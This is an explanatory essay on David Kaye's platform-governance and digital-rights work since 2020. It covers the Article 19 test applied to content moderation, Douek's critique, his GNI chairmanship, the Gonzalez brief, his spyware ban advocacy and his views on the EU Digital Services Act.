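# David Kaye's Work on Platform Governance and Digital Rights since 2020

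## The legal test Kaye brought from the UN post

David Kaye is an American law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and a former State Department lawyer. From August 2014 to July 2020 he was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to monitor and report on one right or one country. In a podcast interview with the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2023), Kaye said the job consisted of writing to governments about suspected violations, such as the arrest of a journalist, visiting countries, and reporting to the UN on broader themes. His official visits included Turkey, Ethiopia, Mexico, Tajikistan, Ecuador, Japan and Liberia, and most of his thematic reports dealt with expression in the digital age.

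His main posts since then, according to UCI Law's *David Kaye* profile and Kaye's own curriculum vitae, are:

- UC Irvine School of Law: professor since 2012 and director of its International Justice Clinic
- Global Network Initiative (GNI), a membership body of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics: independent board chair from 2020, a post he has since left
- ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation: international board member since 2020
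- Lund University, Sweden: Fulbright visiting chair in public international law, 2023–24
- Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law: US independent expert since February 2024
- Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania: visiting scholar, 2025–26

Much of this work rests on one legal test, which comes from a treaty of 1966.

### Article 19 and its three conditions

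Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions, which states may never restrict. It also protects freedom of expression, which covers seeking, receiving and passing on information and ideas of every kind, across borders and through any medium. States may restrict expression only if they show that they have met three conditions. Kaye's (2018) *Report of the Special Rapporteur* set them out roughly as follows.

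1. **Legality.** The restriction must stand in a law that the state adopted by its regular procedures. The law must be precise enough to separate lawful from unlawful expression and to limit officials' discretion. A secret rule fails at once. Independent courts should generally have oversight.
2. **Legitimacy.** The restriction must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. "Rights of others" covers a good deal, including privacy, life and participation in public affairs.
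3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The state must demonstrate that the restriction protects that interest, or is likely to, and that it imposes the least possible burden on expression. Asserting necessity is not enough.

A restriction must meet all three conditions. This applies even to the laws against incitement to hatred that Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to adopt.

Disputes are often about the third condition. In the March 2023 interview, Kaye discussed proposals to ban TikTok in the United States, whose backers feared that the Chinese government could access American users' data or manipulate what they saw. National security is a permitted aim, so the proposals met that part of the test. Kaye objected that nobody had shown the public strong evidence that TikTok was worse than its competitors, while a ban would cut off tens of millions of people. He added that a ban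 based on such weak evidence would make it harder for the United States to criticise governments that block platforms, as Nigeria had done with Twitter.

### From states to companies

All of this binds states. Facebook is not a party to the Covenant, so a user whose post it deletes has no claim against it under Article 19. To apply human rights standards to companies, Kaye used the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and people who suffer harm should have a remedy. For a company, "respect" means a public commitment from its leadership, regular assessment of its risks to people's rights, action to reduce those risks, and a complaints procedure that works. Where local law conflicts with human rights, the company should honour the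 rights as far as it can.

In 2018 few internet companies applied human rights principles, and most that did used them only for handling government demands. Kaye's report that year, which the digital rights group EFF described as the first from the UN on regulating user-generated content, extended the principles to the companies' own rules. He argued that the platforms had developed a kind of "platform law" that was neither clear nor consistent and gave users little remedy. Under the heading "human rights by default", he proposed that companies write the standards of legality, legitimacy and necessity into their terms of service and follow them in content moderation (decisions to remove, label, demote or recommend posts).

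Legality and necessity are straightforward to apply to companies. Legality means that a company's rules should be specific enough for users to predict what will get a post removed, with real cases or detailed hypotheticals to show how moderators apply them. Necessity means that companies should disclose what they weigh in judging a violation and explain when they use milder measures, such as warnings or age limits. A company may take the size and function of its service into account. Kaye also wanted notice and appeal for users, a published body of "case law", and perhaps an independent "social media council" modeled on a press council. The report has no matching passage on legitimacy, so it leaves open which aims from a list meant for governments a private company may pursue.

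Kaye gave companies two reasons to adopt human rights law as their standard. First, a platform with users everywhere cannot sensibly adopt one country's law, and its own idea of "community" values shifts with its business model. Second, human rights law gives a company more leverage when it refuses a censorship order, because it can cite obligations the government itself has accepted rather than its own terms of service. Kaye took the case to general readers in his 2019 book *Speech Police*, on the struggle among companies, governments and activists to set the rules for online expression. He wrote there that it was archaic to think private ownership frees the platforms from any duty to uphold the rights of the people they affect.

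The idea spread quickly. By May 2021, *The Arrival of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021) was describing Kaye's approach as mainstream. *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* (Di Stefano, 2024) later called the 2018 report a turning point.

### The suspension of Donald Trump's account

The best-known case for this approach had begun three weeks earlier, on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Trump, still president, posted about the events on Facebook and Instagram. That evening Facebook blocked him from posting for 24 hours, and the next day it extended the block indefinitely. The case went to the Oversight Board, a panel of 20 members whom Facebook had chosen to review its moderation decisions.

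The legality test applies here to both the posts and the penalty. The Oversight Board (2021) found the violation severe because the posts had encouraged and legitimised violence. But it called the indefinite suspension "indeterminate and standardless" in *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021). Facebook's normal options were to remove the content, suspend the account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. Instead, it had made up a penalty without clear criteria and kept complete discretion over when to lift it, which the legality condition exists to prevent.

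The legitimacy requirement looks easier to meet because the aim was public safety, which falls under both public order and the rights of others, including the right to life.

The Board agreed with Facebook on necessity, finding "a clear, immediate risk of harm" at the time of the posts (quoted in Soave, 2021, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Initial Suspension of Trump*). But an immediate risk justifies a restriction only while it lasts, so it cannot justify a penalty with no end date. The Board therefore upheld the suspension, rejected its indefinite length, and gave Facebook six months to decide on a proportionate response consistent with the rules for other users.

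Facebook answered in June. Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) records that the company set a two-year term, until 7 January 2023, after which it would assess "whether the risk to public safety has receded". In effect, this set a date for checking whether the restriction still met the necessity condition.

In October 2022, as the date approached, Kaye wrote *Human rights standards should guide company decisions*, an essay for a Stanford–UCLA conference on whether social media companies should restore Trump's accounts. By the reasoning of his 2018 report, the company would have to show that keeping Trump off was still necessary. Twitter did not wait for such an assessment. Its new owner, Elon Musk, announced on 19 November that Trump could return (Patja, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2022). Facebook and Instagram let him back early in 2023.

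Applying the test exposed a penalty that Facebook had invented for one user, and Facebook replaced it. The test gave much less guidance on what the replacement should be. The Board's list of normal penalties included both a fixed suspension and a permanent ban, and the Board left the choice to Facebook.

### Douek's objection

The main scholarly criticism, Evelyn Douek's *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), centres on that leftover discretion. Douek calls the article a "sympathetic critique" and thanks Kaye in it for debating in good faith. It appeared in UC Irvine's own international law journal.

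Douek concedes that human rights law offers a shared vocabulary for arguing about rules, requires decision-makers to give reasons, and has no obviously better alternative. Douek also accepts that it can make a company more willing to resist a repressive government. Facebook invoked human rights law in 2020 when it said it would challenge a Thai order against a million-member group that criticised the king, although it blocked the group in Thailand in the meantime.

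Douek is bothered by how readily the companies signed up. Businesses with a single-minded interest in growth do not usually volunteer for constraints, so perhaps this one does not constrain them. To check, Douek proposes asking whether a platform's lawyer, after consulting human rights law, would feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway. Douek thinks the answer is often no, for several reasons.

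One problem is that states made this law for themselves, and parts of it fit companies badly. A government could not ban most nudity and spam, yet a platform that had to carry it all would be close to unusable. Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020 alone. It is also unclear which of the permitted aims a company is competent to judge. Kaye had written in a 2019 UN report on online hate speech that companies are in no position to assess threats to national security and public order as governments do, and that hate speech restrictions on those grounds should follow a legal order from a state. If that also applies to other kinds of speech, the Trump suspension is harder to justify than it first looked, because no state had ordered it and Trump was the head of the government. It would have to be justified as protecting the rights of others.

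Human rights law is also indeterminate. Facebook should not need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong, and in harder cases, where guidance would help, the law's sources conflict. The EU's top court has accepted, and in some cases may require, automated filters that block certain content at upload. The American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech, and a former Inter-American rapporteur and Argentina's supreme court have read it that way. When Douek wrote, no authoritative ruling had settled how Article 19 applies to upload filters, so a company could choose the answer it preferred.

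Scale makes this worse, because human rights cases concern a particular person and often a particular statement, while a large platform makes decisions about billions of posts and will inevitably get many wrong. Douek thinks the useful question is which errors a moderation system should favor, and a test for judging one restriction at a time does little to answer it.

The last worry is that companies will gain legitimacy they have not earned. Facebook had published four human rights impact assessments of its effects in developing countries. Together they were shorter and shallower than the civil rights audit it commissioned for the United States alone, and the remedies it promised were mostly extra staff, better language support and projects already under way. Researchers who watched its policy staff write rules did not see them refer to concrete human rights norms. Douek also points out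 that clear rules, stated reasons and proportionate penalties are features of most decent legal systems. The Trump decision supports her point to some extent, since one can object to a punishment invented after the offence without relying on an international covenant.

### How far Kaye's reply goes

Kaye mostly accepts the premise of the complaint that human rights law is law for states. He returned to the relation between company rules and public law in *Platform Rules and Public Norms*, a book chapter of August 2022, and in the 2023 interview he said that companies do not have human rights obligations in the way states do. But companies do affect people's rights, and under the Guiding Principles they should identify and address those effects. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human rights law has nothing to do with companies, but Douek doesn't think that. It leaves open the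 narrower question of which aims a company may pursue.

Kaye had answered the indeterminacy objection in a 2019 essay, which Douek quotes at length. He wrote that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from" in the European and Inter-American courts, newer African courts, national courts in democracies and the UN's own bodies. This answers the claim that there is no law to apply, but it is a weaker reply to Douek's point that these bodies reach different results. Kaye seems aware of the problem. In 2022 he and the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad published *Convergence and Conflict*, an article on global and regional hate speech standards, and in the 2023 interview he said that human rights law has no definition of hate speech and that international lawyers find the subject difficult.

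Kaye puts more weight on human rights as a common language. Speaking in September 2023 to Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, he complained that "Americans don't speak human rights" and so argue about speech in constitutional terms that don't work well in other countries. He also said that as Special Rapporteur he had expected the groups most exposed to online abuse to want state intervention, but they were often the ones asking the state not to censor on their behalf. A shared vocabulary lets these groups challenge a company or a government in terms that both claim to accept. Douek also grants this benefit, but two sides can use the same vocabulary and still disagree.

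Events since 2021 have mostly supported Douek's argument about unearned legitimacy. Kaye had always asked companies for more than a change of wording. His 2018 report called for published cases, enforcement data and real remedies, and warned that legislatures and courts might have to act if companies failed to provide them. But compliance was voluntary, and companies' promises constrained them little because a new owner could drop them. Kaye told York that platforms, especially Twitter, seemed to be retreating from their earlier commitments to free expression.

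The three-part test is weakest at scale, and Kaye's early suggestions of ombudsmen and a social media council only partly help, since such bodies can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes. Risk assessment, another part of his framework, is a better answer. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also assess the risks of their operations as a whole, and in 2018 Kaye wanted those assessments to cover the ranking of users' feeds and the development of automated tools. This approach is much closer to the system-wide view Douek asks for, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 made a version of it a legal duty for the largest platforms.

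## Chairing the Global Network Initiative and running the UC Irvine clinic

Under the Guiding Principles, companies assess their own risks, so someone else has to check whether they do it honestly. Since 2008, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has tried to do this for the risks that arise when a government wants a company to hand over user data, remove content or restrict communications. Kaye became the independent chair of its board in October 2020, a few months after leaving the UN. GNI's scope is narrower than that of Kaye's 2018 report, which also covered the rules companies write for themselves. Facebook's suspension of Trump, for example, would fall outside GNI's work because no government had asked for it.

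### How GNI works

Companies that join GNI commit to its Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy and to more detailed guidelines for carrying them out. Independent assessors periodically examine each company's policies and how it handled a selection of government demands. GNI's board reads their report and decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to apply the Principles and is improving over time. GNI publishes an overview of each round of assessments, but the full reports on individual companies stay confidential.

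Four groups of members, which GNI calls constituencies, choose their own representatives on the board. The advertisement for Kaye's successor, Global Network Initiative's *GNI Seeks New Independent Chair for Board of Directors* (2024), gave these numbers:

| Constituency | Members | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | 10 |
| Human rights and press freedom groups | 38 | 5 |
| Academics | 25 | 3 |
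| Investors | 10 | 2 |

The board has 22 seats, including those of the independent chair and a vice-chair from one of the non-company groups. Companies held almost half the seats but made up less than a fifth of the initiative's membership. When Kaye was appointed, the company representatives included staff of Google, Microsoft, Vodafone and Orange.

The chair is unpaid and works perhaps five to ten hours in a normal week. The chair runs board meetings, seeks consensus among the four groups, represents GNI to governments, and helps to recruit companies and raise money. The job description doesn't give the chair the power to investigate a company, publish an assessment or overrule the board.

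### Kaye's term as chair

On 22 July 2020, the Global Network Initiative (2020) announced Kaye's appointment as chair to succeed the London lawyer Mark Stephens. In January 2024 it announced that Kaye intended to step down within the first quarter of the year. The search for a replacement took longer, and he stayed on in an interim capacity when a new board came in that May (*GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!*, 2024). Vicky Bowman, a former British ambassador to Myanmar, was to take over on 24 June (*GNI welcomes Vicky Bowman as Independent Board Chair*, 2024). However, *GNI Welcomes David Kaye as New Member* (2024), which announced on 29 October that he had returned as an academic member, puts the end of his term as chair in August.

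During those years GNI carried out its fourth round of company assessments, the largest up to that time, and its third strategic review. Its membership grew from 90 in January 2024 to more than 100 by May, and it changed its bylaws to make the board smaller. These were the organisation's achievements, and in its June 2024 farewell notice GNI thanked Kaye only for "helping" to lead the review, expand the membership and guide cooperation among members as governments brought in new digital laws. Such a notice is also unlikely to include criticism. Kaye published some work under his own name in this period, including a 2020 article on internet regulation with GNI's Jason Pielemeier.

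Critics of GNI usually complain that the companies it assesses help to fund it and that outsiders can't see the results. EFF resigned over secrecy in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when the law stopped company members from telling other members what the US government had made them do. The chair's duties add to the funding problem, since the chair is supposed to raise money from companies and preside over the board that judges them.

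In GNI's partial defense, the chair takes no salary, foundations and governments also contribute money, and companies do not have a majority on the board. Confidentiality also has a purpose, since a company would be unlikely to show human rights groups how it handled a secret police request if they could publish the details. Board members therefore probably learn things they could not learn otherwise, but this does not help a user who wants to know whether a particular company gave in to a particular government.

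Kaye set a stricter standard for spyware companies in October 2022, when he told the European Parliament that a company's human rights policy is "window dressing" without transparency, external oversight and remedies, according to an unofficial transcript in Ferrarese's *Staatstrojaner gefährden Grundrechte und Demokratie* (2022). By that standard, GNI provides external oversight but little transparency.

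### The clinic and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Kaye can take sides in his work at UC Irvine's International Justice Clinic, whereas a GNI chair has to keep companies and their critics talking to each other. The clinic's students do legal research, interviews and fact-finding, give presentations to governments, and draft policy papers and court briefs, according to UCI Law (2023). In January 2023, the clinic and ARTICLE 19 filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in the US Supreme Court. Two students did much of the research and drafting.

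In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a family whose daughter was killed in an ISIS attack in Paris sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act. They argued that Google was partly responsible for her death because YouTube's recommendation system had pushed ISIS videos to users. Two lower courts ruled for Google under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The Supreme Court was asked whether Section 230 still applies when a company's own software recommends a user's video to other people.

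The family argued that it does not. Their argument is reasonable intuitively, since YouTube decides who sees a video next, not the person who uploaded it. Even the appeals court that ruled for Google suggested that such sweeping immunity was probably based on an outdated idea of how well companies can screen what people post. In their brief, ARTICLE 19 (2023) and the clinic concede part of the family's complaint, that recommendation systems have sometimes spread misinformation and "widely-reviled content" and that companies rarely disclose enough about how these systems work.

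The brief first answers that the claim still depends on the video being illegal. If recommending an unlawful video can lead to a ruinous lawsuit, a company's safest course is to remove anything that might be unlawful, including much that is lawful. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in 1959, when it said that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has inspected, leaving the public with fewer to read.

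The brief then turns to international law. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and under Article 19 a government may not make a private company impose unnecessary limits on speech. The brief argues that a company should have to remove a post only after an independent court has found it unlawful. The supreme courts of India and Argentina have made a platform's liability depend on whether it knows of such a ruling by a court or other proper authority. The EU's top court held in a 2021 copyright case that recommending videos based on users' profiles does not by itself mean that a platform knows of illegal content.

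The EU ruling is the closest to the Gonzalez case, and it helps Google. But none of these systems protects platforms as fully as Section 230. In the EU, a platform can lose its immunity once it knows about a specific illegal post, while American courts have generally applied Section 230 even after a complaint. The foreign cases therefore support some protection for recommendations, but they don't show that it has to be as broad as the American version. The brief also offers rather weak support from international law for the court-order rule. It cites Kaye's own 2018 report and an earlier court submission by ARTICLE 19, so both organisations were relying partly on their own work, although a footnote discloses that Kaye directs the clinic.

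Next the brief considers whether software could remove only the illegal posts. According to the brief, this works fairly well for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in any context and which companies can match against a database of known files. "Terrorist" content is harder because the same video may be propaganda, news or evidence of a war crime. The Syrian Archive, which collects such material for human rights investigations, had tracked the removal of hundreds of thousands of posts and videos documenting abuses in Syria. In May 2021 Facebook wrongly removed posts by Palestinian Arabic speakers as terrorist content, partly because its language software made more errors in that dialect. After Germany required platforms to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours, Twitter deleted anti-Muslim tweets by two far-right politicians and a satirical magazine's parodies of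 them.

The evidence about accuracy comes from the tools of that period, so better software would weaken it. The argument about incentives would still hold, because a company that fears lawsuits can set even a very accurate system to remove anything doubtful.

The brief's final argument is that the Court should leave reform to Congress. Rules on transparency, competition and fair procedure need fact-finding that a court cannot do in one lawsuit. This fits Kaye's general view that governments may regulate platforms if they do it carefully. Leaving reform to Congress offered little to the Gonzalez family, however, because Congress had been discussing changes to Section 230 for years.

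Kaye directed the clinic, sat on ARTICLE 19's international board, and chaired GNI, of which Google is a founding member, all at the same time. The brief states that no party's lawyer wrote any of it and that only the two organisations and their members paid for it. Its position also follows from his 2018 report, which said that public institutions should generally decide complex questions of fact and law. There is no sign that Google influenced the brief, but people who already think GNI is too close to its member companies could reasonably point to his overlapping roles.

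In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case to *Gonzalez*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the families of people killed in an Istanbul nightclub had not shown that Twitter intentionally gave substantial help to the attack. The facts in *Gonzalez* were similar, so the Court saw no need to consider Section 230 and sent the case back to the appeals court. ARTICLE 19's *United States* called the two decisions a "clear victory" for free speech. They averted the outcome that the brief warned about, but they rested on anti-terrorism law and left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

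### Spyware: from a moratorium to a ban

Kaye wants platforms to apply the three-part test. With the most intrusive spyware, he came to think that the product itself cannot pass it.

He first made a more limited demand, calling in a 2019 report to the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance software until, as NDTV reported, there were rules to stop governments using it to spy on opponents and critics. Few people took up the idea. Interest grew in July 2021, when a group of journalists published the Pegasus Project, an investigation of the Israeli company NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which gives its operator access to everything on a phone. The people identified as targets included at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and more than 600 politicians and officials, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #254 Spyware Accountability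 in Global South* (2025). The United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist, Apple and Meta sued the company, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and Costa Rica joined the call for a moratorium.

By October 2022 Kaye was asking for more. Kaye (2022), in *Here's what world leaders must do about spyware*, argued that no government should have a tool like Pegasus and no company should be able to sell one. He knew that a ban would take time and proposed three things to do meanwhile:

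- stricter export controls across the world
- national laws that let victims sue those responsible, including foreign governments
- a process for phone makers, social media companies and others to warn users and one another about attacks

His model was the campaign against landmines, which began in the 1990s with little hope of a ban and produced a treaty in 1997.

On 27 October Kaye made this argument to the European Parliament's PEGA committee, which was investigating the use of Pegasus and similar spyware. Much of his testimony concerned the burden of proof. Governments say they need spyware to fight terrorism. Kaye replied that under human rights law the state must show that it meets every part of the test, including that no less intrusive tool would do, rather than balance its need against privacy. NSO Group's lawyer had told the committee in June that he could not discuss particular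 customers or cases. Kaye said that without evidence, legislators should assume that the spyware fails the test. He called a ban "the correct answer" and the moratorium of 2019 the minimum.

Sophie in 't Veld, who was writing the committee's report, agreed with much of this but asked what Kaye would say to people who point out that spyware can also catch "evil people". She also wondered what a European standard could do about Russia, China or Israel, and what a remedy means when the state that should protect the victim is the attacker.

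Kaye's argument about proof partly answers the question about criminals, because a tool's usefulness does not show that a milder one would fail. But a government could meet that burden in a particular case, with good evidence and a judge's approval, so the argument supports strict regulation rather than a ban. To justify a ban, Kaye needs his other claim, that software like Pegasus takes in a person's whole digital life and cannot separate a criminal plot from everything else on the phone. That claim is partly about technology, so if someone built a version that could collect only the messages a judge had authorised, the case for banning it would be much weaker.

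The Parliament did not go as far as Kaye. The committee's draft report in November asked for an immediate moratorium, and Access Now's *EU Calls For Spyware Moratorium, But No Ban To Protect Human Rights* criticised it for not going further. Agence Europe's *Spyware, MEPs call on Member States to regulate and justify use* reported that on 15 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted, by 411 votes to 97 with 37 abstentions, non-binding recommendations that would allow spyware under conditions. A country would have to investigate allegations of abuse thoroughly and bring its law into line with European court rulings and Venice Commission recommendations.

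### The Venice Commission's report

In October 2023, a few months before Kaye joined the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly urged Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Azerbaijan to investigate possible abuses of spyware and to tell the Commission how they used it, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for investigations*. The assembly's president then asked the Commission for a study. The Commission adopted the resulting spyware study, *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* (2024), at its plenary session of 6–7 December 2024.

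The report favours regulating spyware over banning it. Its definition of spyware covers software that secretly enters a device and lets the operator track the user's location, read data and messages despite encryption, and control the microphone or camera. Kaye said in June 2025 that the report sets "very strict rules" for police use of these tools within a country. That month, Iain Cameron, the Venice Commission's Swedish member, presented the report's findings on spyware and journalists to a Council of Europe media committee on the Commission's behalf (Venice Commission, 2025). Kaye belonged to the body that adopted the report, but it doesn't necessarily state his own views.

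German law allows spyware only for a fixed list of offences, forbids its use where it would reveal only the most private parts of someone's life, and requires approval in advance. Tošić (2026), in *The Negation of Human Rights Under the Pretext of "Security"*, describes these rules but still recommends a complete ban for Serbia. She gives the same reason Kaye gave in 2022, that the software takes almost everything on a device, including other people's data, so a court order for specific information cannot really limit it. *Spyware and state abuse* (2025), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also concludes that only a full ban is compatible with human rights.

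Kaye still wants a ban on spyware, but he now puts more effort into narrower measures. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, he said that governments should narrow the scope for spyware as much as possible, "if not banning them", and added that a ban did not seem to be under consideration. He criticised the EU's Media Freedom Act for allowing some use of spyware against journalists. He also asked whether European governments would apply the Commission's rules at all, and whether they would apply them to their companies' exports. Limiting spyware at home while licensing its sale abroad would only move the abuse elsewhere.

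He put more faith in sanctions and lawsuits, which cost the companies money. His example was the $168 million that a US jury had just awarded Meta against NSO Group, though he warned that the award might not hold. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages, which made up nearly all of the award, to about $4 million and ordered NSO Group to stop targeting WhatsApp. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of the spyware company Intellexa, and three other executives linked to it. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist spied on with Predator, the spyware Intellexa sold, waited almost five years for a ruling.

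Legislators have moved more slowly. Rijtano found that the Parliament's 2023 recommendations for victims, including a fund for their legal costs, had still not been carried out in November 2026. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that the EU still had no law specifically on the misuse of spyware. In July 2026 researchers at Citizen Lab found that the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a retired member of the European Parliament, had been hacked with Pegasus while he was serving on the PEGA committee.

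## Kaye on the Digital Services Act and its critics

The European Union has regulated platforms much more readily than spyware. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 has applied to the largest platforms and search engines since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Kaye has commented on it since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in December 2020. In 2024 he warned that politicians could abuse it, and in 2025 he told the US Congress that it was not censorship.

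### How the law works

Under the DSA, content is illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. The DSA itself contains no list of forbidden speech. Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must make a decision and inform them of it. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

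When a platform removes or demotes a post, it must explain why to the user, including whether the post broke the law or only the platform's own terms. The user can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute settlement body, or go to court. The settlement body's decisions do not bind the platform.

Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must assess each year the "systemic risks" their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public security, public health and children.
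- They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, with attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights.
- They must pay for an independent audit every year.
- They must keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data.

The Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. As a last resort, it can seek a court order suspending a service in the EU.

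Most of the argument about free speech concerns the first two duties, because they cover more than illegal content. Recital 84, in the law's explanatory preamble, includes disinformation among the things platforms should consider. The DSA does not settle what they should do about a false statement that breaks no law.

### Kaye's criteria and the "Orbán test"

In December 2020, Kaye and Jason Pielemeier, then GNI's policy director, set out what they wanted from platform laws in a Project Syndicate article, *The right way to regulate digital harms*. They started from the three-part test and added several recommendations. Companies should disclose much more about their moderation and share sensitive data with regulators and vetted experts. Users should have more control over what they see and be able to appeal to an independent body. Regulators should be accountable too, and courts rather than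 companies should decide about politically sensitive content.

They thought an EU proposal to make companies of every size remove terrorist content within an hour failed to meet these standards. They expected that the dominant companies could afford to comply, that smaller ones would struggle, and that a good deal of acceptable content would be taken down.

The DSA does well on transparency, researcher access and appeals, but less well on clarity, since "systemic risk" is a very broad term, and on the role of courts. A platform that receives a notice has to judge for itself whether the post is illegal, and it has a reason to remove it before any court has ruled. Kaye's clinic argued for the opposite rule in its *Gonzalez* brief.

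In 2017, Kaye described European efforts to regulate the internet as a major threat to free speech, as Techdirt reported that year in *Europe's Ongoing Attack On Free Speech*. He was more favourable to the DSA in *The Risks of Internet Regulation*, a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, but he recommended judging such laws by an "Orbán test", an idea already current in Brussels. Under this test, lawmakers ask whether they would be comfortable if Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, or someone like him enforced the law.

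Kaye's main worry about the DSA was Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for it. Three days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Breton wrote to Elon Musk about illegal content and disinformation on X and demanded an answer within 24 hours. He sent similar letters to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Nearly 30 free expression groups, including ARTICLE 19, objected that he had treated disinformation as if platforms had to remove it, when the DSA only requires them to assess and reduce risks. Kaye agreed and called Breton's approach bullying. He also criticised Breton for threatening, during the French riots of July 2023, to ban platforms that carried "hateful content", which Kaye considered beyond a commissioner's authority.

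Kaye blamed Breton more than the law. He wrote that the DSA mostly avoids giving governments tools to demand the removal of specific lawful content, and he hoped that courts and the Commission's staff would restrain politicians. But a law passes the Orbán test only if it is safe in the hands of a bad official, which makes it difficult to separate the law from its use. In the same essay, Kaye criticised an American child safety bill for giving enforcement powers to elected state officials, and said a neutral, independent regulator would reduce the danger. The Commission is not such a regulator, because its members are politicians whom national governments nominate.

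Techdirt's *Even The Most Well-Meaning Internet Regulations Can Cause Real Harm* drew a harsher conclusion from Kaye's essay, that the DSA's structure makes it a tool for suppressing speech. Its example was the Commission's guidelines on election disinformation. An EU official had told the *Financial Times* that platforms would have to follow the guidelines or explain what they were doing instead, and would be fined if they did neither.

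### Reservations about the UK's Online Safety Act

Kaye had more objections to the text of Britain's Online Safety Act of October 2023, which focuses more directly on content. It requires companies to act where they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that content is illegal. Platforms are bad at judging users' intent across millions of posts, so Kaye expected them to remove controversial but lawful material to stay out of trouble. He also thought the definition of content harmful to children was broad enough to make companies block health information about gender identity or reproduction. Age checks would require personal data from adults as well as children.

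His most serious concern was private messages. The Act lets Ofcom, the British communications regulator, order companies to scan them for child sexual abuse material, which could undermine encryption. The heads of Signal and WhatsApp indicated that they would leave Britain if Ofcom enforced this. Kaye noted that Ofcom seemed to be avoiding such orders, but the power remained in the law.

### The 2025 testimony

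On 3 September 2025 Kaye appeared before the House Judiciary Committee at a hearing called "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". The other witnesses included Nigel Farage, leader of the party Reform UK, and Lorcán Price, a lawyer at Alliance Defending Freedom International, a Christian legal organisation.

In *Written Testimony of David Kaye* (2025), Kaye called it "entirely incorrect" to describe the EU's main digital laws as censorship. He argued that the DSA had kept the existing rules on illegal content and added rights for users and disclosure duties for companies. He repeated his concerns about age verification in Britain, but said that the Online Safety Act was open to challenge in court and could hardly count as censorship. That defense is fairly weak by Kaye's own standards, because judicial review helps to correct a bad law but does not make a vague law precise.

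Kaye considered the Trump administration the real threat to Americans' speech. His examples included the arrest of a student over an opinion essay, the screening of visitors' social media, and pressure on broadcasters from the Federal Communications Commission. He also said that the Federal Trade Commission had held up a merger of two advertising firms until they committed to run advertisements on X. These examples are a good reason to doubt the motives of some of the DSA's American critics, but they do not show that the critics are wrong about the DSA.

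The testimony is mostly consistent with the 2024 essay. In both, Kaye prefers rules about a platform's procedures to rules about what people may say. Defending the law is also compatible with objecting to an official who exceeds it. But the emphasis is very different, and the written testimony does not mention Breton. In 2024 Kaye wrote that the DSA went beyond existing rules by addressing how platforms handle objectionable but lawful speech, whereas he told Congress that it "did not establish new rules for speech". These statements can both be true if the DSA regulates only procedures. Critics argue that pressure on procedures eventually changes which speech stays on platforms.

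### What a regulator may ask about climate disinformation

False statements about climate change are a good test of the Digital Services Act because most of them are legal. Kaye wrote about them in a 2026 research paper, *Climate Disinformation, the Digital Services Act and Freedom of Expression*, which UCI Law lists among his publications. He also spoke on the subject in Amsterdam that February, according to the programme for the DSA Observatory's *The DSA and Platform Regulation Conference* (2026).

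The DSA does not name climate disinformation as a systemic risk. EU DisinfoLab's *Platforms' policies on climate change misinformation* (2025) points out that this leaves enforcement discretionary. The environmental law group ClientEarth wants less discretion. Its *Digital distortion* (2025) argues that platforms already break the DSA when they fail to treat climate disinformation as a systemic risk.

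If the Commission agreed with ClientEarth, it could easily ask a platform for information under the three-part test, because answering restricts nobody's speech. It could ask, for example, whether the platform's recommendation system pushes false climate posts to people who did not look for them, and whether the platform earns money from those posts. The Commission could also ask for changes that apply to every viewpoint, such as clearer labels on advertisements. It could not properly demand that a platform delete every post claiming that global warming is natural. No law forbids that claim, so the demand would fail the test's legality condition.

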